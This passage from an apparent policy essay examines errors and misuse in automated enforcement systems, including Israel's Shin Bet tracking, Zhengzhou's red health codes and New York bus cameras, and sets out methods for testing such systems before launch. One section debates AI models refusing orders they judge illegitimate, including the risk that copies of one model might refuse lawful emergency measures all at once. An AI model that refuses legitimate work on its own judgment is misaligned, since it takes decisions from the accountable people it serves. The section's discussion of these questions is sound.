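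Estimates of the total number of wrongful orders differ widely. All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* (2021) reported that Justice Isaac Amit spoke of "almost 400,000 people" at an Israeli Supreme Court hearing in January 2021. In the judgment in the same case six weeks later, *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021), the court's deputy president, Hanan Melzer, wrote that location errors had put tens of thousands of people into needless quarantine.

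Part of the difference comes from what people count as wrong. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* (2020) found that only 3.5% to 4.6% of the people whom the Shin Bet located were infected. More than 95% of the orders were wrong if that means every order to an uninfected person. But quarantine is meant for people who might be infected, and even among contacts whom the ministry found by interviewing patients, only 24% tested positive. A fairer standard is whether the person had been within two metres of a patient for 15 minutes, but nobody checked that on a random sample.

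Successful appeals come closer to that standard, but they give only a range for the error rate. In the first week of July, 12,000 people appealed successfully, or 17% of everyone who got a message. If the people who didn't appeal had received wrong orders just as often as those who did, the share would be 54%, or about 38,000 people. The true rate is probably between the two, since reversal rates tend to overstate error rates. It could be lower still if overwhelmed hotline staff released some people who really had been close to a patient.

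The State Comptroller of Israel's *The State of Israel Response to the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020) gives a higher success rate. Between 1 July and 26 August, 62% of objections succeeded, 13% were rejected, and the rest were closed for other reasons. This figure seems to cover all quarantine orders, including those based on interviews. Interviews produced about a quarter of the contacts in those weeks, judging by the numbers in Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or's *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing* (2020), which mistakenly calls the contacts patients. By February 2021, more than half of the people who got a message were objecting, and about two-thirds of those objections succeeded. At least a third of the orders were therefore unjustified, based on those figures, which the court cited.

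The estimates also cover different periods. The figure of 12,000 is for one week, while Amit's covers ten months. Verfassungsblog reports that about 40% of the messages proved unjustified when examined. That rate would produce Amit's number if the ministry had sent about a million messages, which is plausible because the Shin Bet had already located 499,577 contacts by early August. *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps* mentions a much lower figure, a false-positive rate of 5% after the first month. If that means the system flagged 5% of the people who had not been near a patient, most of the orders could still have been wrong.

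The tracking also had benefits. In The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens*, the Shin Bet cites a health ministry report which found that 59,326 infected people were identified only through the tracking, and that it had probably prevented 304 deaths. These figures come from the ministry that used the system, but the alternative, interviews, was performing badly at the time. In a sample of 76 interviews from Jerusalem that the comptroller examined, 64% had begun four or more days after the diagnosis. Preventing hundreds of deaths may justify many mistaken quarantines, provided that people can get out of them quickly.

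The court accepted that the law authorising the tracking was constitutional but objected to how the government used it. Ministers kept the tracking in place for all patients even after tripling the number of interviewers and starting mass vaccination, and they never set measurable criteria for reducing it. The privacy regulator and the Shin Bet itself had both recommended using the tracking more narrowly. From 14 March 2021, the court allowed tracking only for patients who refused to cooperate with interviewers or reported no contacts. Six of the seven judges supported the ruling, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, by Israel's mission in Geneva. Parliament then ended the tracking, as Ravia and Hammer (2021) report in *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking of COVID-19*.

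Wrongful quarantine orders in Israel came from misuse as well as error. In January 2021 the police arrested a health ministry contractor on suspicion of sending his former partner official messages that put her into quarantine four times. The ministry had become suspicious after her repeated appeals. All Israel News also spoke to a man who said the tracking system itself had wrongly sent him into quarantine four times, including for times when he was at home alone. The ministry rejected his appeals, though from the outside his case would have looked much like hers.

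### Zhengzhou's red codes

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors from across China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. In June, many found that their health codes had turned red. People in China needed a green code on their phones to enter public places or use transport, and red was meant only for people with COVID-19 and their close contacts.

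Zhengzhou's Communist Party disciplinary authorities counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that 446 of them were already in the city, while the other 871 got red codes after scanning a Zhengzhou code from home. Phoebe Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed depositors who had come to protest and sent them home.

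China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that Feng Xianbin, who ran the "social governance" department of the city's epidemic command centre, decided with his deputy, Zhang Linlin, to turn the codes red. They asked two officials responsible for social stability and health codes, and a manager at a city data company, to carry out the decision. Feng lost his party and government posts, Zhang Linlin got a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three got demerits. The investigators called it a typical abuse of power and found that all five had broken the provincial rules on changing codes. The software evidently did not enforce those rules, since it let a few people turn more than a thousand codes red without any sign of infection.

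The announcement didn't explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer details. One depositor said the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red, which suggests that somebody had linked the customer list to the household register.

Depositors' health codes turned red again about two weeks after the punishments. On 8 July, nine depositors from different provinces told Sixth Tone that their codes had turned red although they hadn't left their cities. Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong, said hers turned green within minutes of a call to Zhengzhou's hotline. According to one depositor, around 400 of them had been planning to gather in Zhengzhou that day. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that the city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade the previous night.

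That explanation could be true. For example, an upgrade might have restored an old list of red codes. Sixth Tone spoke only to depositors, so it's unclear whether the fault affected anyone else. But if it affected only depositors, the system must still have held some record of who they were, weeks after the scandal.

### Error and misuse

Moscow's system became oppressive through error, without anyone having to intend harm. A bad proxy produced false breaches, the system automatically issued fines for them before anyone had checked, officials denied the problem, and the appeals process left people to prove their innocence. The programmers could point to the decree, the IT department to its data, and the mayor's office to the right of appeal. Fixing any one of the four faults would have helped a great deal. If the city had admitted the mistakes, for example, it could have cancelled every fine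 based on a night-time request without waiting for complaints.

Zhengzhou's system became oppressive through misuse, when officials turned a working system against people who wanted to protest.

Looking at who was harmed can help distinguish error from misuse. Moscow's errors affected people who were asleep, in hospital or struggling with a faulty phone, whatever their politics. The people given red codes in Zhengzhou were customers of the same bank, which had nothing to do with their risk of infection. An auditor can check for such patterns by comparing the people a system flags with groups that officials might want to target, such as protesters, journalists or people who are suing the city.

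Frequent errors also hide misuse. If a system makes thousands of mistakes a week, a wrongful order against an operator's former partner attracts no attention, and "technical issues" is a believable excuse. Reducing errors therefore makes misuse easier to detect, though it doesn't prevent it.

### Which safeguards address which problem

| Safeguard | Effect on error | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
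| Purpose limit in the code | Little: Moscow used its app for the stated purpose | Strong: officials would have to forge evidence |
| Logged manual changes that need a second approval | Little: most errors are automatic | Strong, if the second person is independent |
| Expiry date | Limits how long the harm lasts | Limits the time available for misuse |
| Deletion of data | Can do harm by destroying proof of innocence | Strong against later searches |
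| Outside audit | Strong, if it checks a random sample | Strong, if it includes the log of changes |

A purpose limit in the code would have made the biggest difference in Zhengzhou. If the system had accepted a red code only with the reference number of a positive test or a contact record, the officials would have had to forge 1,317 medical records, which takes longer, involves more people and leaves evidence. Israel set its limit in law, barring the Shin Bet from helping to enforce quarantine. Oddly, this led the government to argue against restricting the tracking to uncooperative patients, because the public might then see it as enforcement.

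A second approval does little to prevent misuse if both approvers answer to the same boss. In Zhengzhou, two officials agreed on the plan and three others carried it out. The second approver should therefore work for a separate organisation, such as a hospital. The log should also trigger an alert for patterns such as one contractor sending the same woman into quarantine four times.

Expiry dates did not stop Israel from repeatedly extending its tracking of patients. The law allowing it was to last six months, and each authorisation under it lasted at most 21 days. But the government renewed the authorisation 12 times without a gap, and when parliament dissolved, a constitutional provision automatically extended the law by almost another six months. An expiry date works better if renewal depends on a published test. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, had itself proposed one,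 which would have allowed tracking of all patients only when there were more than 4,000 new cases a day.

The Shin Bet at first deleted its data after seven days, and later after 14. The comptroller found only four incidents in which it had broken the rules in ways that could affect privacy. Moscow's rules let the city keep data from a two-week quarantine for a year. Russian media also reported that anyone could use a database of fines to look up the names and passport details of thousands of people who had broken self-isolation rules. But if all data is deleted immediately, someone accused of going out may lose the location data they need to prove otherwise. The operator should keep the data a person needs for an appeal until the deadline has passed, and block any other use of it.

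Outside auditors can find both errors and misuse, but someone has to act on their findings. Israel's comptroller published his findings in October 2020, and the government continued the tracking until the court intervened in March 2021. In Zhengzhou, the party's investigators named and punished the culprits in less than a week, but they did not answer the question about the bank data.

### Six systems under different governments

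The pandemic systems were emergency measures. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) looked at AI systems outside the pandemic and asked whether the features that enable authoritarian practices depend on the type of government. They chose six systems from six countries and traced each through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. They used public sources, including audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and news investigations, most of which they read in July and August 2025. They expected the features to vary significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern.

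They list six recurring features. Most of the systems had several of them, but each row of this table gives just one example.

| System | Feature | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender, which the Israeli army used to select targets in Gaza | Over-reliance on automation: operators could defer to its recommendations | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, China | Mass collection and centralisation of data, including medical and utility records | Expanding |
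| Sfera, a facial recognition payment system in the Moscow metro | Use of administrative or military systems for coercion: police used it to find protesters | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans, run by British police | Gaps in law and oversight: a patchwork of recommendations instead of regulation | Expanding |
| Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States | Weak compliance by users: police gave vague reasons for their searches | Expanding |
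| SlimmeCheck, a test for welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Harm to protected groups: more mistaken flags for non-Dutch applicants | Scrapped after bias audits |

Flock's cameras also show a weakness of logs. Police have to record why they search the database, but an auditor can't do much with a vague entry. The cameras often belong to businesses and residents' associations, and informal sharing with the police has let federal agencies get around state laws on the data. Sania and colleagues conclude that a fragmented system can be as hard to control as a centralised one, because nobody is clearly responsible for it.

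The claim that these features don't follow regime type is partly convincing, since democracies clearly do build systems that have them. But the study can't show that the type of government makes no difference. It covers one system per country, each with a different purpose, so a contrast between Xinjiang and Amsterdam could come from the government or from the difference between policing and welfare. It also records whether a feature is present more than how severe it is, which puts a discontinued welfare pilot alongside mass detention. Most importantly, Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work. Democracies probably differ most in these restraints, which include courts, auditors and newspapers. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and warn against generalising widely from six cases.

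The study's evidence points to such a difference. The only system that officials formally dismantled was in the Netherlands, and the two with independent evaluations were Dutch and British. The pandemic cases are similar. Israel's tracking probably confined far more people by mistake than Moscow's app fined, but it ended after an auditor, a privacy regulator and a court all criticised it in public. In Moscow, even the president's human rights council couldn't get the fines cancelled. Any government can build a system that is faulty or easy to misuse, but independent institutions seem to make it harder, though not impossible, to keep such a system running. Israel's correction took a year, and the American and British systems in the study are still growing.

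### Complete enforcement and dissent

Even an accurate system that nobody misuses may be dangerous if it enforces every rule completely. People sometimes change bad laws by breaking them. In countries that banned gay sex, many people broke the law unnoticed for decades, which let them meet, organise and eventually persuade others that the ban was wrong. If the police had caught every offender, there might have been nobody left to campaign.

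Protesters who practice open civil disobedience break the law in public and expect the police to catch them. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, her arrest led to a boycott. Perfect detection would not have prevented the boycott, but a system that stopped her from boarding the bus might have. Preventing an offence therefore threatens open dissent more than fining people for it. The red codes kept some depositors from reaching Zhengzhou. In Moscow, residents who had taken part in earlier protests reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, and Sania and colleagues connect those arrests to Sfera.

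Automation also removes officials who might refuse an order. A government that wants to oppress people usually needs many clerks, police officers and soldiers, any of whom can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. An inspector visiting Karabulatova would have seen that she couldn't get out of bed and might have left without fining her, but the app left no one to make that decision.

This protection is easy to exaggerate. None of the five people in Zhengzhou appears to have refused, and three were carrying out somebody else's decision. Officials can also refuse for bad reasons, as many in the American South did when courts ordered them to desegregate schools. But even rare refusals can be useful. If 20 people have to cooperate and each has a 5% chance of refusing or leaking the plan, the chance that at least one will do so is 64%, compared with about 10% if only two people have to cooperate.

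Complete enforcement could in principle also constrain people in power. Luxmoore reports that the Russian activist Alyona Popova suggested a surveillance system for government officials. A health code system that automatically published every manual change would be a modest version of her idea.

### Machines that refuse

If machines replace the officials who might refuse, perhaps the machines should be able to refuse too. Anthropic, an AI company, proposes this in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The constitution says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those people and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether those seeking power are using fair methods, remain accountable to bodies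 such as courts and elected legislatures, and are acting openly.

By those criteria, a model in charge of Zhengzhou's health codes should have refused to turn them red. The officials had no authority to order it, were evading the province's rules, and were passing off a crackdown on protest as disease control. Moscow's app is a harder case because the mayor had issued a public decree with a plausible health purpose. A model might have reported that the fines looked wrong, but it would have had less reason to stop issuing them. Refusal is therefore mainly a safeguard against misuse.

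It is also easy to get around. The officials could have given the model a list of identity numbers to update, without mentioning the banks. They could have used a different model or none at all, since changing a code from green to red doesn't require AI. In Xinjiang, according to the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, advanced AI collects the data but simple rules determine who is detained. Anthropic's constitution applies only to its general-access models, so it might not cover one built specially for a government.

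A more basic objection is that this lets a machine, or the company that trained it, judge legitimacy, and voters can't remove either. Lazar's complaint that Google and Apple took a decision belonging to public health authorities would apply more strongly here. A model might also mistake a lawful but unusual emergency measure for a power grab. Human officials disagree, so some would probably carry the measure out, whereas copies of one model might all refuse at once. Anyone who could persuade the model that an elected government was illegitimate could also paralyse the state.

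Part of the answer is that refusing is much less drastic than resisting. Under the same constitution, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, so it may decline a task but should not sabotage it or deceive the people in charge. Officials can still do the work themselves, but it then depends again on people who might refuse. A model that obeys every order isn't neutral either, because its maker has decided in advance that whoever controls it is legitimate.

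Lawmakers could take most of this judgement away from the model. They could list the orders that the system must refuse, such as a red code without a medical record, and require each refusal to be sent to a named official and an outside body. The model would then apply a purpose limit that the legislature had approved, and anyone who disagreed could challenge the list in court. This wouldn't help if the legislature ordered the oppression. The system would then either obey the legislature or follow its maker's idea of legitimacy, and people who distrust both have a good reason to keep human officials in the process.

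## Testing before deployment

A list of orders that a system must refuse protects people only if the software refuses them. An agency can check this before launch by having someone give the system those orders. It can also test the coded rule, the reviewers and the appeals process. Six tests make a sensible sequence, because each one costs more, or exposes more people to mistakes, than the one before it.

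| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cases written from the specification | Missing exceptions, wrong boundaries | Situations nobody thought of |
| Two teams coding the rule separately | Points that the law leaves open | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Replay on past cases | Differences from what officials used to decide | Officials' own mistakes, and cases they never recorded |
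| Shadow run: real cases, but no notices or penalties | Bad maps, poor pictures, the true number of flags | Faults in letters and appeals |
| Warning period: real letters, but no penalties | Wrong addresses, confusing letters | Evasion, and mistakes nobody reports |
| Staged launch: real penalties in a few places | Evasion, overloaded staff | Very rare faults |

### Cases written from the specification

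In the first test, testers invent people, decide what should happen to each of them under the rule, and run their details through the program. A few cases can be enough to expose a fault. For a study of tax software for 2005, Nina Olson, the US National Taxpayer Advocate, made up four taxpayers, some of whom qualified for relief after Hurricane Katrina. Several of the programs did not prompt users about it.

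A quarantine app might request selfies at random times, as Moscow's did, to enforce a rule that people must stay at home unless they need medical care.

| Person | What the app receives | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep at 3 a.m. | No answer until 8 | No breach, and no more requests at night |
| At home with a dead phone | No answer and no location | No breach; someone rings another number or knocks on the door |
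| At home with no signal | A selfie taken on time that arrives four hours late | No breach; the time of the photograph counts |
| In an ambulance | No answer, and a last location away from home | No breach; requests stop until the person is home again |
| Unable to use a phone | No answer to any request | No breach; the person leaves the app, and someone visits or asks a carer |
| Wrongly enrolled | Selfies from an office | No breach; the authority ends the monitoring and cancels any penalties |
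| At the shops, phone left at home | No answer for 40 minutes | Someone checks, and a fine follows only if the person was out |
| At the shops with the phone | A selfie from two kilometres away | A person reviews the evidence and can issue a fine |

The last two rows are needed because an app that never fined anyone would pass the first six. The app gets no answer from either the person who is asleep or the person who left the phone behind, so no setting can fine the second without also fining the first. Designers can therefore learn from a page of invented people, before anyone writes code, that a missed selfie may justify a check but never a fine.

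An agency's list of legal exceptions is a good source of test cases. City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* explains that a commercial vehicle may double-park to load for up to 20 minutes if it doesn't block the only lane in that direction. The test set therefore needs a van that loads for 19 minutes and one that loads for 21. Writing these cases shows that the system can't tell them apart, because a camera on a passing bus records the van for only a few seconds. In practice, the exception depends on the appeal, where the driver has to produce evidence of the loading time. This may be acceptable, but the agency should decide that deliberately.

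Disputes in other cities can supply test cases. In Los Angeles, a couple are contesting a $293 bus-lane ticket with dashcam video that they say shows them turning into a garage (Silva, 2026, *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket*). On Long Island, Newsday reported that school-bus cameras in Suffolk County covered the full width of divided highways. Drivers on the far side of the median got tickets for not stopping, and argued that they were no threat to the children. Testers elsewhere can include a car that waits in the bus lane for pedestrians before turning, and a car across the median from a stopped school bus.

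### Comparing related cases

Testers can check only a few invented cases if a lawyer has to work out the right answer to each. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for those answers by changing one fact and checking that the result moves in the right direction. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) worked with tax experts to define 16 rules for how results in related cases should compare, and generated tens of thousands of invented taxpayers to check them. For example, if two people differ only in age, the older should never get a smaller refund. The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, failed every test of the income limit for married couples claiming a certain tax credit.

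Tests that compare two people at a time can miss errors that affect everyone. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that wrongly taxes all income at a flat 12%. It charges $2,400 on an income of $20,000 instead of $2,168, but still passes a test that a higher income never means less tax. To catch this error, the paper proposes comparing three incomes on either side of a tax bracket boundary and checking that the rate at which tax increases changes there.

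The researchers built this check into a team of AI agents that wrote tax software from official publications. On the hardest task, a small model's worst attempt out of ten passed 45% of the test cases without any comparison tests, 55% with tests on pairs and 69% with the new comparison tests. Today's models would score much higher, so the improvement is more interesting than the totals. The researchers graded the programs against one they had written themselves, so the scores would be less reliable if they had misread the law.

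An enforcement agency can use the same method. Adding 1 mph to a car's speed should never reduce the penalty, and adding a valid permit should never result in one. Recording the same drive every 20 seconds instead of every 10 shouldn't change the number of tickets. Two of the three versions of the speed-limit code compared earlier would have failed that last check.

### Two teams and one rule

The 52 programmers who coded one commute showed how differently people can read the same speed limit. An agency can find such differences by giving the written rule to two teams that don't talk to each other and running both programs on the same data. It then sends each difference to the named person responsible for the choice the rule left open. The teams should not agree on definitions first, because the test is meant to reveal their disagreements. When legally trained people coded part of Australia's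 Copyright Act, their versions diverged unless they had agreed on the key terms beforehand, which is a reason to agree on terms for the final version.

Language models can serve as extra teams at little cost. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models write ten provisions of EU law as code. They then used a solver, a program that searches for combinations satisfying given conditions, to list the facts on which any two versions gave different answers. About half of the comparable pairs differed on at least one set of facts. In one case, eight models split four to four on whether the AI Act bans a system, marketed to police, that infers people's race from their faces. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause, so the split reflected a real ambiguity.

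The method can't reveal mistakes that the versions share. Two of the models misread a provision on unfair contract terms in the same way, and Vernie and Grabmair found this only by reading the code. Models trained on similar text may well share more mistakes than two human teams would. Two small human teams and several models from different companies might be a sensible mixture.

Official certification can miss the same kind of problem. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes a case involving vote-counting software in New South Wales, Australia. The law was ambiguous about how to transfer votes when several candidates won at the same stage, and the prose of the official specification contradicted its outline of the program. The certified software followed the defective reading, which changed the result of a real council election.

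The same paper runs every admissible reading of Italy's electoral law on the full data from the 2022 general election to measure how much the choice of reading matters. An agency could run the same kind of test on a year of camera data. If two readings of a parking rule produce the same tickets for the whole year, the lawyers can settle the point later, but if one produces 10,000 more, they need to settle it before launch.

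### Replay on past cases

In a replay, the program decides cases that people have already decided, so its answers can be compared with answers that didn't come from the programmer. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, coded the law on which South Korean companies count as small or medium-sized, and compared the results with 10,901 yearly statements by listed companies. The program agreed with 83% to 86% of them. Agreement rose to between 89% and 90% after Bae added a transitional provision that let some firms keep their old status until March 2018.

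Four language models also coded the law, and Bae graded their programs twice, once against the companies' statements and once against Bae's own version. In exploratory results, giving the models the right provisions seemed to help less when the companies' statements were the standard. A program can score well only because it interprets the law the same way as the person grading it. The finding about the transitional provision is more useful to an enforcement agency, which must also handle expiring permits, temporary orders and penalties that changed halfway through the year. Replaying several years of cases tests whether a program applies the right rule on each date.

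Past decisions can be wrong, though, because companies can misstate their status and reviewers sometimes approve or reject cases incorrectly. Jalopnik's *Over 40 Percent Of NYC Speed Camera Tickets Get Thrown Out* quotes a city audit that found errors in 11.7% of a sample of cases that New York's camera contractor had rejected, so a program that disagrees with such a rejection may be correct. Old records also leave out most of the drivers whom an officer saw and ignored. A program could therefore reproduce every past ticket and still fine thousands of people who would never have got one. This makes replay more useful for finding disagreements for a lawyer to read than for producing a score.

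### Shadow runs and sample sizes

A shadow run tests the whole system on live cases but stops before sending any letters. Boston's transit agency, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), did something close to this in February 2026, when it ran cameras on four buses for 30 days. NewBostonPost's *Four MBTA Bus Cameras Caught 26,000 Violations During 30-Day Pilot* (2026) reports that an official put the system's accuracy at 85%. If this means that 15% of the 26,000 flags were wrong, the cameras produced about 3,900 false flags for human reviewers to catch.

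The agency began mailing educational notices in October and plans to launch formally in 2027. A year earlier, according to meeting notes from the City of Cambridge (2025), it had hoped for a soft launch in spring 2026 and intended to use the pilot to choose its contractor. Testing before awarding the contract is a good idea because a supplier has the most reason to fix faults while it can still lose the job. The delay is less worrying than a fixed launch date would be.

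To measure the error rate, people should judge a random sample of the penalties the system would have issued, without seeing its decisions. Suppose they check n cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

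p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean cases, the agency can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. If it does find errors, it needs a bigger sample to show the same thing:

| Errors found | Upper bound on the error rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6,300 |

The agency has to choose the sample size in advance, because an error-free sample means very little if the agency kept drawing samples until it got one. If it finds an error and changes the software, the cases from before the change no longer count. The cases must also come from all the places and hours in which the system will operate, since 3,000 photographs from one camera on a sunny afternoon show only how that camera works in those conditions.

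Even a 0.1% error rate can affect many people. New York's automated cameras issue more than 40,000 violations a day, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. At that volume, a 0.1% error rate would mean 40 wrong tickets a day, or nearly 15,000 a year.

Random samples are also bad at finding a rare fault that strikes under particular conditions. England's variable-limit speed cameras made about 2,650 errors in 6 million activations, or one in roughly 2,260. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 activations contains none of them is

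(1 − 2,650/6,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The agency would need about 6,800 cases for a 95% chance of including even one. The checker would then have to recognise it, which is hard if the photograph shows a car at 58 mph and the record wrongly gives the limit as 50.

Testing at the moment the limit changes is much more efficient. An engineer can change the sign, drive a car past immediately before and after, and compare the limit the driver saw with the limit the camera applied. If one in five such passes triggered the fault, ten passes would have an 89% chance of revealing it. An agency therefore needs both a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and targeted tests at boundaries, such as the minute a limit changes, the point where a bus lane ends, the day a permit expires and the night of a software update.

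### New York's bus cameras

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) mounts cameras on its buses to catch drivers who block them. In August 2024, the MTA announced that it would begin using 623 buses on 14 routes to enforce the rules on bus stops and double parking as well as bus lanes (MTA, 2024). The cameras send pictures to the city's transport department for review. Each new route is supposed to start with a 60-day warning period.

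The roughly 3,800 mistaken tickets mentioned earlier came from two routes that year, the M79 and the Bx35, and more than 870 of them went to legally parked vehicles. The M79's bus lane is broken up by zones where parking is allowed, and the cameras hadn't been set up to recognise those zones. Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, reports that most of the other tickets, about 3,000, went out during what should have been the warning period. Many of those drivers may have blocked a bus, but they should have received a warning letter instead of a fine.

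An MTA spokesman told Rose that the warning period normally serves as a "shakeout phase" for finding such glitches. Here the second mistake removed that safeguard against the first. A warning period is a coded rule too, with a list of routes and a start and end date, so it needs its own test cases. For example, blocking the lane should result in a warning on day 60 and a ticket on day 61.

Human review should have caught at least the legally parked cars. The city's transport department said a person looks at every case, but declined to say how many reviewers it had or how they had missed hundreds of mistakes. Some of the mistakes were obvious. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the photograph on his ticket showed his car outside the bus lane. Another, George Han, received about a dozen tickets and contested them without success. Letters of apology came after a television station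 covered the story. The MTA cancelled all 3,800 tickets and promised refunds.

Hayden AI, which supplied the cameras, told Rose that the errors "had nothing to do with the AI or the technology" and were a configuration problem. This is probably true, and it is a strong reason to test the configured system on the actual street. Someone with a car and a list of the legal parking spaces along East 79th Street could have found the fault in an afternoon, whereas a random sample from the whole city could easily have missed it.

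The programme has grown a great deal since then. It covered 63 routes in June, according to MTA (2026), and BKReader's *Traffic Camera Enforcement Coming to Two New Brooklyn Bus Routes* reported two additions in October, each with a 60-day warning period. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported in January that the number of drivers caught blocking bus stops on 50 of the routes had dropped by 40%. Quigley (2026), in *The MTA bus routes that slowed down after cameras began ticketing*, found that bus speeds had risen by 5% overall but dropped by at least 2% on nine or more routes. The MTA blamed construction work for the biggest drop.

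Quigley also saw dozens of cars in the Bronx with their boots open or towels over their number plates, and the MTA's data showed a marked increase in unreadable plates. Some of the fall in drivers caught may therefore come from drivers hiding their plates. Neither a shadow run nor a warning period would have revealed this, because drivers have little reason to hide their plates when they don't face a fine.

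### Warnings and staged launches

Another weakness of a warning period is that people don't complain much about mistakes that cost them nothing. Few complain even when they have to pay. In Suffolk County, owners contested only about 14,000 of 201,614 school-bus camera tickets, according to an audit reported by Newsday. The number of complaints about warnings is therefore close to useless as a measure of error, and the agency has to check a random sample of the warnings itself. It should also call some recipients to ask whether the letter reached the right person and whether they understood it.

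After that, the agency can start issuing real penalties in a few places. Each stage should last until the first appeals are over, so that the agency knows how the early cases turned out before the system expands. If letters take two weeks, people have a month to appeal and decisions take another month, a stage needs at least two and a half months. The first places should be difficult ones, such as a street with loading bays, a school and a bus lane that stops and starts. The agency will learn more from them than from an easy street, although it may prefer an easy street for the first week's publicity.

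### Testing for abuse

None of these tests covers deliberate misuse. For that, the agency needs a team whose job is to act like an official with bad intentions. Suppose the team gets an ordinary staff login, a list of 50 invented people who have organised a protest, and a week to make their lives difficult. It might try the following:

| Attempt | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Order the 50 people into quarantine without a medical record | The system refuses |
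| Look up one person's number plate out of curiosity | The system demands a case number, and the lookup triggers an alert |
| Ask for camera footage to solve a burglary, without a court order | Staff refuse |
| Lower the threshold for a penalty on one street only | The change needs approval from another organisation |
| Delete the record of any of these attempts | A copy survives outside the agency |

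The third attempt would test a real rule. According to an MBTA presentation (2025), Massachusetts law forbids using bus-camera pictures for anything except enforcing bus lanes and stops, unless a court orders it. The abuse team can check whether the rule works by calling the office and claiming to be a detective who urgently needs pictures.

The team should then repeat the attempts with an administrator's login, and again as a manager and a subordinate working together, since the red codes in Zhengzhou involved five officials. For each attempt, the team records whether the system stopped it, somebody noticed it, it was logged but nobody noticed, or it left no trace. A log is of little use if nobody reads it, so the team should wait to see who contacts them about the attempts.

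This kind of testing is limited because testers can only try what they think of, and staff may be more careful in a week when they expect a test. It also can't show what would happen if a mayor ordered the controls switched off, but it does show how many people the mayor would need and what evidence they would leave.

### Error rates by group

A system that works well on average may still work badly for some people. A phone detector, for example, might mistake a hearing aid for a phone, or be less accurate for people with dark skin at night. The agency should compare the share of innocent people the system would penalise in each group. Precision suits this comparison less well because it also depends on how often each group breaks the rule.

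Small groups need extra cases. Suppose the agency checks 3,000 innocent drivers, of whom 150 (5%) wear hearing aids. If the system makes no errors, the agency can conclude that the error rate is below 0.1% overall, but only that it is below 2% for drivers with hearing aids. To reach 0.1% for that group, the agency would need 3,000 drivers with hearing aids, which it won't get from ordinary footage. It can ask volunteers to drive past the camera repeatedly, but recruiting more volunteers is usually better than adding passes, because passes by the same person are not independent cases.

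Equal error rates don't make a system fair if all of its cameras are in one neighbourhood. The agency should also estimate how many wrong penalties the system will issue in each district.

### Planting wrongful cases in the appeal route

The appeals process needs testing too, as a recent case from New York suggests. ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side helps Army veteran with mistaken vehicle identification* (2026) describes a veteran living upstate who got a ticket from a speed camera in Brooklyn for a car that wasn't hers. She sent proof but lost her appeal, so she called the television station.

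A city sent Gary Allette, a disabled Navy veteran, a parking ticket for a number plate that belonged to a city bus. In June 2026 it acknowledged that he didn't have to pay, but it then sent him 13 more tickets in under a month, each with a picture of the same bus, according to the Post-Journal's *County resident given citations for license plate* (2026).

Before launch, an agency can test its appeals process by sending volunteers penalties that it knows to be wrong and having them appeal like anybody else. The staff who decide appeals shouldn't know which cases are planted, and an outside auditor should keep the list so that no volunteer ends up in court. Some volunteers should receive deserved penalties, because otherwise a department that cancelled every penalty would get a perfect score. The volunteers should include people who are bad at arguing, have no internet access or write in another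 language.

By the same sampling arithmetic, if reviewers cancel all 60 wrongful penalties, the share they would wrongly uphold is probably below 5%. The agency should also test for Allette's problem by repeating the original mistake after a volunteer wins an appeal. If the volunteer is penalized again, the staff closed the case without correcting its cause.

### Criteria for launch

The agency should publish its pass marks before testing begins, because it is tempting to lower them once the results are in and the cameras are already on their poles. These numbers are one proposal for a system that fines drivers in bus lanes and issues about 200 penalties a day:

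| Test | Condition for launch |
|---|---|
| Specification cases | All correct, including every exception and both sides of every boundary |
| Two codings | A named person has decided every point on which they differ over a month of data |
| Replay | A lawyer has read every disagreement with past decisions, or a random 300 if there are more |
| Shadow run, after human review | At most 1 wrong penalty in a random 475 |
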